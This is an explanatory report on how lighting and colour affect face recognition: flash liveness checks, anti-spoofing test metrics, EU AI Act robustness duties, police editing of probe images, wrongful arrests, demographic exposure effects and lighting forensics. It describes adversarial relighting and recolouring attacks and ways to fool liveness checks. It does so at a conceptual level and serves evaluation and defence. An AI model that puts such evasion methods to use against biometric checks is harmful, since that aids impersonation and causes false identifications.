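Some liveness checks light the face with a random series of colours from the phone's screen while the camera records how the face reflects them. CITeR's slides list random coloured light as an example of an "involuntary" challenge in ISO/IEC 30107-1, the part of the international anti-spoofing standard that sets out the main concepts. An involuntary challenge requires no action from the user, unlike a voluntary one such as blinking on request.

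In one colour channel, a picture taken during flash *k* is roughly

*Iₖ* = R × (f(N, L) + *cₖ* × f(N, P))

where L is the room light, P is the light from the screen, and *cₖ* is the screen's brightness in that channel. Subtracting two pictures gives

*I*₁ − *I*₂ = R × (*c*₁ − *c*₂) × f(N, P)

The room light cancels out, and this should include light from a steady coloured lamp, which is useful against an attack like AdvColor. The check can then test whether the colours appeared in the right order and whether the reflected light varies across the picture as it would on a curved face. This works only if the face stays fairly still and the camera doesn't change its exposure or white balance between pictures.

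Ordinary webcams can record such reflections. *Turn Your Face Into An Attack Surface* (2026) studies them as a privacy risk, because they could reveal what is on someone's screen during a video call. When one half of the screen gave off more blue light and the other more red, the webcam recorded a matching difference between the two sides of the face. Under the test conditions, the smallest area that produced a detectable reflection was a sixteenth of the screen. A liveness check can use the whole screen, so its signal should be stronger.

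Bright surroundings make the screen's light harder to detect. If the screen adds 5 per cent to the light on a cheek with a pixel value of 150, the value rises by about 7 levels. In surroundings 20 times as bright, the screen adds only 0.25 per cent, and the value rises by less than one level.

Random colours can expose a recording, but they don't rule out a fake that responds live. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026) tested a similar problem using random gestures. In 108 live sessions, some with real users and some with face-swapping software, an existing detector had an AUC of 0.878 while the person stayed still and an average of 0.988 during the gestures. The gestures made the fake easier to spot, and response time alone gave an AUC of 0.732.

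To pass a flash check, face-swapping software would have to relight the fake face correctly for each colour without a noticeable delay. This is harder than playing a recording, but relighting software is improving. Fitzsimmons and Czajka suggest that an attacker could get past such checks by adjusting their reflected face in real time, but they did not test this. No recent published study seems to have tested a flash check against coloured or projected light.

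### What the standard tests measure

ISO/IEC 30107-3, the part of the standard that covers testing, defines the error rates that laboratories use for anti-spoofing. Three of them are relevant here:

- APCER is the share of attacks of a given type that the anti-spoofing check classifies as real.
- BPCER is the share of genuine attempts that the check classifies as attacks.
- IAPAR is the share of impersonation attacks that get through the complete system, including the face match.

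Suppose a laboratory presents 100 prints. If ten pass the anti-spoofing check and eight of those also match the victim, the APCER is 10 per cent and the IAPAR is 8 per cent. The laboratory also has to measure the BPCER, using attempts by real users, because a check could stop every attack by rejecting everybody.

An APCER applies only to the attacks and conditions in the test. The research model in the AdvColor tests accepted 7 per cent of the prints in ordinary light, so a laboratory that tested them only in that light would report an APCER of 7 per cent. That figure would be correct, but it would not show that the model accepts far more of the prints in coloured light.

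NIST's main anti-spoofing test also doesn't show how well checks that use flashing colours work. Ngan, Grother and Hom, in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (2023), evaluated passive software, which can't use flashing colours. According to Biometric Update, the test covered software from 45 developers, and its impersonation attacks included silicone masks, printed photographs and screen replays.

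NIST's 2025 list of face evaluations includes recognition, age estimation, image quality and morph detection, but no evaluation of adversarial light or colour. The image quality track checks for bad exposure, but a face under adversarial light is not necessarily badly exposed, and detecting a defect does not test whether an attacker can exploit it.

Commercial laboratories also test anti-spoofing products at several levels. Biometric Update reports that BixeLab tested FaceTec's product against presentation attacks at Levels 1 to 3 and against Level 5 injection attacks, in which the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds false images into the system. A pass is useful evidence about the attacks tested, but little evidence about attacks with a coloured lamp unless the laboratory included them.

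Public research collections have a similar gap, and no standard public test appears to include adversarial light or colour. Fitzsimmons and Czajka list twelve anti-spoofing datasets, which mostly contain prints, replays and masks. None contains optical projections or lists light chosen by an attacker as a type of attack. Their own Ghost Attack collection adds reflected faces. Howard and colleagues tested commercial products in dim and warm light but did not choose the light to fool the software.

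### Robustness duties in the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act requires certain high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to change their outputs or performance by exploiting their weaknesses. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, their protections must include, "where appropriate", measures against adversarial examples, which the Act describes as inputs designed to cause an AI model to make a mistake. Relit photographs of faces and pictures of faces lit by a projector fit that description.

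The duty covers only some face recognition systems. The biometrics entry in the European Union's *Annex III High-risk AI systems referred to in Article 6(2)* (2024) covers remote identification but excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be. To count as remote identification under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), a system must be meant to identify people, do so without their active involvement, and compare them with a reference database. Lawful searches of recorded pictures can count, as can live searches.

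A system that picks people out of a crowd would therefore normally be covered, which makes dodging attacks relevant to Article 15. This entry would not cover a phone that checks only its owner's face, or a bank that compares a new customer with an identity document. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* interprets the guidelines as also excluding identification in which people knowingly take part, such as a sensor at a door. Coloured prints and projected faces mainly threaten these excluded systems, because impersonation usually involves stepping up to a camera and asking for access.

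The duty is also not yet in force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, set 2 December 2027 as the starting date for high-risk systems listed in Annex III. Systems already on the market by then will be covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The regulation gives delays in preparing technical standards as one reason for the later starting date.

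Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum accuracy under attack and names no test. Suppliers must state their system's accuracy in its instructions, and the Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and ways to measure robustness. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) identifies shortcomings in these provisions and tries to connect their legal terms with those used in machine learning. A benchmark for lighting and colour attacks could set limits on the lighting coefficients or curve parameters, search for the worst case within those limits, and report missed and false matches at a fixed threshold. It would also have to repeat the search after the supplier adds a defence, because ColorAT looked much stronger before Cao and colleagues repeated the search against it.

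## Police face searches and photographic evidence

Police seldom control the light in which a camera records a crime. The scene, the camera, compression and the police's own editing may each alter the picture's brightness and colours before anyone searches a database with it. These changes can move the embedding even if nobody intends an attack, and a false match may harm someone who was never near the camera.

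### From the camera to the candidate list

A search begins when an officer chooses a probe image and then a database, according to ASIS's *New Research Identifies Weaknesses in Policies*. FBI agents, for example, can use the driving licence databases of 21 states as well as federal photographs. The lighting and colour in the probe image can change at several points before the search and once after it.

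| Stage | What can change light or colour | Can the police get the original back? |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | Lamps, daylight, a bright background | No, but another frame or camera may show the face better |
| Camera | Exposure, white balance, built-in face enhancement | Rarely |
| Storage and sending | Compression, screenshots, photographs of a monitor | Yes, if the first recording survives |
| Police editing | Brightening, colour correction, retouching | Yes, if staff kept the unedited file |
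| Examiner's screen | Display settings | Yes |

The camera's own enhancement may be the hardest of these changes to notice. *Surveillance Facial Image Quality Assessment*, a 2026 paper, warns that enhancement modules can create facial features that look unnatural or don't exist. An examiner could then compare candidates' faces against a nose or eyelid that the camera's software generated.

The software returns a ranked list of candidates, and a human examiner compares them with the probe. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025) treats this comparison as a second search through a much smaller database. The examiner can pick the wrong candidate or overlook the right one. A list of fixed length is full even when the right person isn't in the database. In that case every candidate is wrong, as *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy* (2024) points out.

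A score threshold could leave the candidate list empty when nobody matches well, but a threshold is hard to set for probes of unpredictable quality. *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (2026) proposes checking whether different matchers rank the same person first. With severely degraded probes, the method picked the right person in 97 to 100 per cent of the searches it accepted, compared with 66 to 84 per cent for an idealised threshold. But the researchers used artificially degraded versions of good photographs, all of people from one demographic group. Real surveillance pictures often combine bad light with turned heads and partly hidden faces.

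### Edited probe images

In April 2017, a shop camera in New York recorded a man who appeared to be stealing beer. His face was pixelated and partly hidden, and a search with the picture found no useful candidates. A detective thought he looked like the actor Woody Harrelson, so the police searched with photographs of Harrelson instead. They chose someone from the results and eventually arrested him.

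Police documents released through a public records lawsuit, and a 2018 presentation by the New York Police Department (NYPD), show how staff edited probes. They replaced an open mouth with the closed lips of a model found through Google, and closed eyes with somebody else's open ones. They also mirrored half a face to make a whole one and merged photographs of two people who looked alike. They used a blur tool on overexposed pictures to add pixels where the camera had recorded too little detail.

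Changing the brightness is much milder than pasting in another person's mouth, but it can't restore information that the camera didn't record. Suppose a dark picture has a value of 20 on the cheek and 10 in the shadow beside the nose. A common brightening curve replaces each value *v* with

255 × √(*v* / 255)

The cheek becomes 71 and the shadow 50, so the difference between them grows from 10 levels to 21. But if camera noise made the shadow vary between 7 and 13, it now varies between 42 and 58. The examiner can see the nose more easily, but the image the software receives also has more visible noise. Overexposure is worse, because if every pixel in a patch has reached 255, any curve gives them all the same new value and can't recover the lost detail.

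The software can't distinguish recorded features from added ones, so a high score for an edited face may partly reflect the edits. Editing also gives the police more chances to find a look-alike. If they search ten versions of a probe and each returns eight candidates, the examiner could see up to 80 people. An officer who keeps changing the brightness until a high score appears is unintentionally running a crude version of the black-box search an attacker would use for impersonation.

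### Wrongful arrests: light or procedure?

CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to face recognition in recent years. Several cases came to public attention in late 2026.

*How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) describes how Jacksonville police wrongly arrested a 38-year-old man. A court order separated him from his daughter, and the case cost him $45,000. Payne connects the case with other arrests that followed poor use of facial recognition software and weak investigation. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) criticises the force for treating candidate matches as grounds for arrest instead of leads to investigate.

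A Tennessee woman who spent six months in jail makes a similar complaint in her lawsuit, alleging that police in North Dakota had no evidence to corroborate the face recognition match (McConvey, 2026, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*).

In Kentucky, a man spent time in jail after a detective allegedly relied on a face recognition match alone to identify a suspect in a cheque fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges once he showed that he hadn't been at the bank. On 6 November 2026, a federal judge let his lawsuit proceed, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The judge held that the constitution forbids arrests based on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", and that the detective did not have immunity at this stage. The judge did not decide whether the detective is liable.

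Many police forces already had a rule against arrests based on a match alone. The Kentucky complaint cites a department policy of treating matches only as leads. Under a 2012 NYPD memo, a possible match does not establish probable cause, and officers must investigate further before making an arrest. But the NYPD's guidance did not specify how many further steps were enough or how independent of the search they had to be. In one case, officers texted a witness a single photograph of the candidate with the question "Is this the guy…?" and made an arrest after the witness said yes.

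When a witness identifies a candidate found by a face search, it adds little to the evidence against that person. The software selects people who look like the person in the probe image, so a witness who saw the culprit may well recognise the same resemblance in an innocent candidate. Evidence that doesn't depend on appearance, such as a phone record or proof that the candidate was elsewhere, is a much better check.

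Bad light may have contributed to some of these false matches, but no published investigation seems to have established that it did. To test this, an expert would need the original probe, the same software and database, and ideally a better-lit frame of the same person. If the innocent candidate fell far down the list in a search with the better frame, poor light would be a likely cause. If the candidate stayed near the top, the two people may look alike, or the culprit may not be in the database.

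Even a clear result would explain only the match, not the arrest. Lighting can lead the software to list the wrong person, but officers decide whether to arrest someone with no other evidence. Better cameras would probably reduce false leads, but a firm rule requiring other evidence before an arrest would also protect people whom the software misidentifies in perfect light.

### Exposure, brightness and skin tone

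Wu, Albiero and colleagues (2022), in *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics*, measured how exposure affects false matches. They used MORPH, which has 127,319 photographs taken in conditions typical of mugshots. For each photograph, they calculated the average grey level of the skin on the upper face, leaving out the eyes, eyebrows and nose. On a scale from 0 to 255, these levels averaged 139 for Black men, 144 for Black women, 188 for white men and 191 for white women.

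They then compared pictures of different people of the same race and sex, using an ArcFace network and a commercial matcher. For each matcher, they set one threshold for everybody, chosen to give white men a false match rate of 0.01 per cent. The table shows the false match rates as percentages.

| Group | ArcFace, both medium | ArcFace, both extreme | ArcFace, one dark, one bright | Commercial, both medium | Commercial, both extreme | Commercial, one dark, one bright |
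|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.0096 | 0.0255 | 0.0052 | 0.0096 | 0.0166 | 0.0019 |
| White women | 0.0359 | 0.1014 | 0.0166 | 0.0528 | 0.0921 | 0.0079 |
| Black men | 0.0374 | 0.0462 | 0.0168 | 0.0034 | 0.0051 | 0.0016 |
| Black women | 0.3273 | 0.5188 | 0.1362 | 0.0263 | 0.0285 | 0.0129 |

"Extreme" means very bright for white people and very dark for Black people, because each group had few pictures at the opposite extreme. The figures for white women with one dark and one bright picture come from a fairly small sample.

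False matches became more common when both faces were too bright or too dark, in every group and with both matchers. Wu and colleagues attribute this to a loss of information, since less variation in the skin's pixel values makes different people harder to tell apart. For Black men, these values typically differed from their average by about 35 levels in pictures of medium brightness and 24 in very dark ones.

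Exposure explains only a small part of the difference between groups in ArcFace's results. At medium brightness, the false match rate for Black women was already 34 times that for white men, and very dark pictures raised it by a further 59 per cent. The commercial matcher's rate for Black women was only 2.7 times that for white men, and its rate for Black men was lower than for white men. The choice of matcher can therefore affect the difference between groups more than exposure does.

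It is also unclear how much skin tone itself matters. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) lists studies with conflicting results. In one, Black men had more false matches than white men among those under 40, but white men had more among those who were older. The brightness measure used by Wu and colleagues can't separate skin tone from lighting, because a low value can mean darker skin, less light or both. They recommend adjusting the light for each person so that skin brightness is between 160 and 205. About 60 per cent of the photographs of white people were in that range, compared with only about a quarter of those of Black people.

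Two pictures of the same person tend to get a lower similarity score when they differ in brightness. Pangelinan, Bezold and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Lights, Camera, Matching*, using pictures of women from the same collection. Across all same-person pairs, the average similarity was about 0.72 for white women and 0.76 for Black women, so white women would tend to have more false non-matches if both groups were held to the same threshold. Overexposure may be part of the reason. In the 1,000 pairs from each group that were closest in brightness, the averages rose to 0.75 and 0.77, and the gap roughly halved.

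Pangelinan and colleagues selected existing pairs of mugshots instead of changing the light, so some of the improvement may have another cause. Two mugshots with the same brightness may be more likely to come from the same camera or from dates close together. They report similarity scores but not how many genuine pairs would fall below a working threshold.

In a typical police search, the probe may be dark while the database pictures are well lit. The results suggest that this difference in lighting would lower the scores of both the right person and strangers. A search that returns only candidates above a threshold score would then tend to miss the right person, while one that always returns eight candidates might list eight strangers. Brightening the probe would remove the difference in average brightness but not restore the lost detail, so it might raise strangers' scores along with the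 right person's. Testing this on real surveillance pictures would be more useful to the police than another test on mugshots.

### Measuring the quality of the light

Software can warn an examiner that a probe image is poorly lit. The main standard for measuring this, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric sample quality — Part 5* (2025), has separate measures for evenness of lighting, brightness statistics, underexposure, overexposure, dynamic range and natural colour. Anyone can inspect its reference software, OFIQ (Open Source Face Image Quality).

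Kabbani, Raja and colleagues (2025), in *Eye Sclera for Fair Face Image Quality Assessment*, describe how a draft of the standard calculated some of these. The underexposure measure counts pixels with a brightness of 25 or less:

score = 100 × (1 − share of pixels from 0 to 25)

If a fifth of the pixels are that dark, the score is 80. The overexposure measure counts pixels from 247 to 255. For dynamic range, the draft used the entropy of the brightness values,

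*H* = −Σ *hᵢ* log₂ *hᵢ*

where *hᵢ* is the share of pixels at level *i*, and multiplied it by 12.5. A picture that used all 256 levels equally would have an entropy of 8 and a score of 100. With only 16 levels used equally, the entropy would be 4 and the score 50.

These measures can miss lighting that misleads a matcher. In the earlier relighting example, one cheek had a value of 120 and the other 80. Neither is near the exposure limits, so both exposure scores would be perfect. The measure of even lighting might change, but an ordinary portrait taken beside a window could have the same pattern.

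Skin tone also affects the scores, because darker skin produces more dark pixels under the same light. Gentric (2024), in *OFIQ Evaluation*, tested an early version of OFIQ. At thresholds that rejected 1 per cent of lighter-skinned people, the lighting measures apparently rejected more than 20 per cent of darker-skinned people. Gentric works for IDEMIA, which makes its own quality software. The test also estimated skin tone automatically from the pictures, so it could have put a badly underexposed lighter-skinned face in the darker-skinned group. Still, eu-LISA, the EU agency for large IT systems, accepts in its Q&A, *OFIQ*, that exposure scores vary between demographic groups, and it promises new measures in the next version.

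Kabbani and colleagues suggest measuring brightness in the white of the eye instead of on the skin. In their tests, this predicted recognition errors about as well, and brightness differed much less between a light-skinned and a dark-skinned person in the white of the eye than on the skin. But they used sharp studio photographs of people facing the camera and altered the exposure artificially. In a typical surveillance picture, the white of the eye may cover only a few pixels.

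NIST also used artificially altered photos to test software that rates image quality. Yang and colleagues darkened mugshots in steps and checked whether the reported underexposure rose with each step. For 34 of the 35 programs, the rank correlation was between 0.46 and 0.87 (1 is perfect). The test changed the brightness and contrast of the whole picture, not the direction of the light.

The police also can't ask a suspect to come back for a better picture. A passport office can take another photo if the first gets a low image-quality score, but for a crime-scene image, a low score can only discourage the search or make the examiner more cautious. The standard sets no thresholds, and because skin tone affects the exposure scores, a written warning to the examiner seems better than automatic rejection.

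### Testing a photograph by its lighting

Lighting can also help show whether a photograph is genuine. If someone has pasted a face into a picture, the lighting on that face may not match the lighting on the other people. The image-forensics researcher Hany Farid and colleagues developed ways to measure this mismatch using the same spherical harmonic coefficients that relighting attacks change.

The analyst fits a three-dimensional model to a face to find the direction of the skin at many points. The next step is to find the nine numbers *vₖ* that best predict the brightness at those points:

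minimise Σᵢ (*Iᵢ* − Σₖ *vₖYₖ*(*Nᵢ*))² over *v*

Here *Iᵢ* is the brightness at point *i*, *Nᵢ* is the direction the skin faces there, and the *Yₖ* are the nine shading patterns. The method assumes that skin reflectance is about the same throughout the chosen area. The analyst does the same for another face and compares the two sets of numbers. Only the relative sizes of the nine numbers matter, because a paler face or a brighter picture increases them all in proportion.

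The one-number light from the relighting example, where skin with a sideways tilt *n* has shading 1 + *b* × *n*, can be used to compare two faces in a photograph. Suppose one person's cheeks, with tilts of 0.5 and −0.5, have values of 120 and 80. Their ratio is 1.5, which gives *b* = 0.4. A second person's cheeks, with the same tilts, have values of 90 and 110, which gives *b* = −0.2. The light comes mainly from opposite sides on the two faces, which would be hard to explain if both people stood next to each other in sunshine.

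Indoors, a mismatch in lighting between faces in a photograph might be easy to explain, because each person could be sitting beside a different lamp. Cast shadows, shiny skin and a badly fitted face model can also produce a mismatch. Noise and compression add to the error, especially in surveillance pictures with few pixels on each face. A mismatch is therefore a reason to examine the file more closely, but isn't proof of forgery.

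The test suits AQ-ARA better than AdvCF. AQ-ARA relights only the face, so in a group photograph the lighting on the altered face could differ from the lighting on the others. However, a small change might fall within the measurement error, and a tight crop leaves nothing to compare the face with. The test would be poor at detecting AdvCF because AdvCF applies the same colour curves to the whole picture. If two people were lit alike before the edit, the curves would change both in a similar way.

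Modern relighting tools make the results of lighting tests harder to interpret. Gong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Light Up Your Face* that many tools change the light on the face without changing the background. A lighting test checks for the resulting mismatch, but the mismatch could come from a harmless edit to a holiday portrait. Other tools relight the person and the background together, which can remove the mismatch and let a manipulated picture pass the test.

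Gong and colleagues built a third kind of tool. It keeps the original light and adds a virtual lamp to the face:

I_new = I + M × ΔI

M is 1 on the face and 0 elsewhere, and ΔI is the light from the added lamp. Gong and colleagues' training pictures also include highlights and soft shadows, which the nine-coefficient model can't represent properly. A real lamp held close to someone's face would also brighten the face far more than a distant background, so an analyst might not be able to tell such an edit from an ordinary photograph. Gong and colleagues designed the tool to improve dark portraits and did not test it against forensic methods.

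A test that compares the lighting on different faces in a photograph is weaker evidence now that convincing relighting no longer takes expert skill. Matching lighting no longer shows that the photograph is untouched, and mismatched lighting may come from a common editing tool. The original file and a record of where it came from are more useful to a court than either result.

### Guidance for examiners

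Editing a probe isn't always wrong. Brightening a dark picture may help an examiner see a scar or the shape of an ear. The danger is that others may later treat the edited picture as if the camera had recorded it. An examiner can reduce this risk by following a few rules:

1. Obtain the earliest available recording and keep an unaltered copy.
2. Log every edit with its settings, the software and the reason for it, so that another examiner can repeat it exactly.
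3. Adjust only the brightness and colour of what the camera recorded, and never add features from another face.
4. Search with the unedited picture as well as each edited version, and keep every candidate list and score.
5. Compare the candidates with the original picture, not with the edited one.
6. Ask a second examiner to judge the candidates without knowing the first examiner's choice.

The searches in step 4 show how much a result depends on the edit. If a candidate ranks first with the original and with several moderate changes in brightness, the edit probably didn't create the match. If the candidate appears only at one setting, the lead is much weaker. Agreement between versions isn't independent evidence, because they all come from the same picture. Another frame from the same video is a better check, and one from a different camera is better still.

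The police should also give the defence the original image, the edits and the complete candidate lists. In 2018, public defenders in several US cities reported that they did not normally receive this information. Without it, a defendant can't find out whether another person ranked higher, or whether the match appeared only after an officer brightened the picture.

### Could an examiner recognise an adversarial edit?

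If the original photo survives, an examiner can often work out what changed. For a colour edit, the examiner can plot each original red, green or blue value against its edited value. AdvCF's usual curves can be too jagged to pass for an ordinary edit, but an adversarial curve with fewer pieces, or one that imitates a familiar filter, could pass.

The examiner could test the suspicious edit more directly by comparing its effect on the similarity score with the effects of 999 random edits of about the same size. If it lowered the score more than all of them, a random edit would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing the same. Relighting attacks should stand out in the same way, because the lighting AQ-ARA finds harms recognition far more than random lighting does.

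This test has weaknesses. People don't edit photographs at random, so a popular filter might disrupt face recognition unusually badly without anyone intending it. The examiner would also have to guess which face recognition network the attacker had used, though attacks that transfer well should work against several. Even a very unusual result wouldn't show who made the edit or why. Evidence of intent would have to come from elsewhere, such as attack software on a suspect's computer or a long series of trial searches.

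Without the original image, an examiner may be unable to tell reliably whether a photograph was edited. If someone changes the real light on their face, there is no edit to find, because the camera records the face as it was lit.

The wrongful-arrest cases above and the published experiments on these attacks include no documented use of adversarial relighting or recolouring against a real police search or in court evidence. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened. A successful dodging attack leaves the police with an unidentified face, as poor lighting or an incomplete database can, so few investigators would have a reason to look for one.
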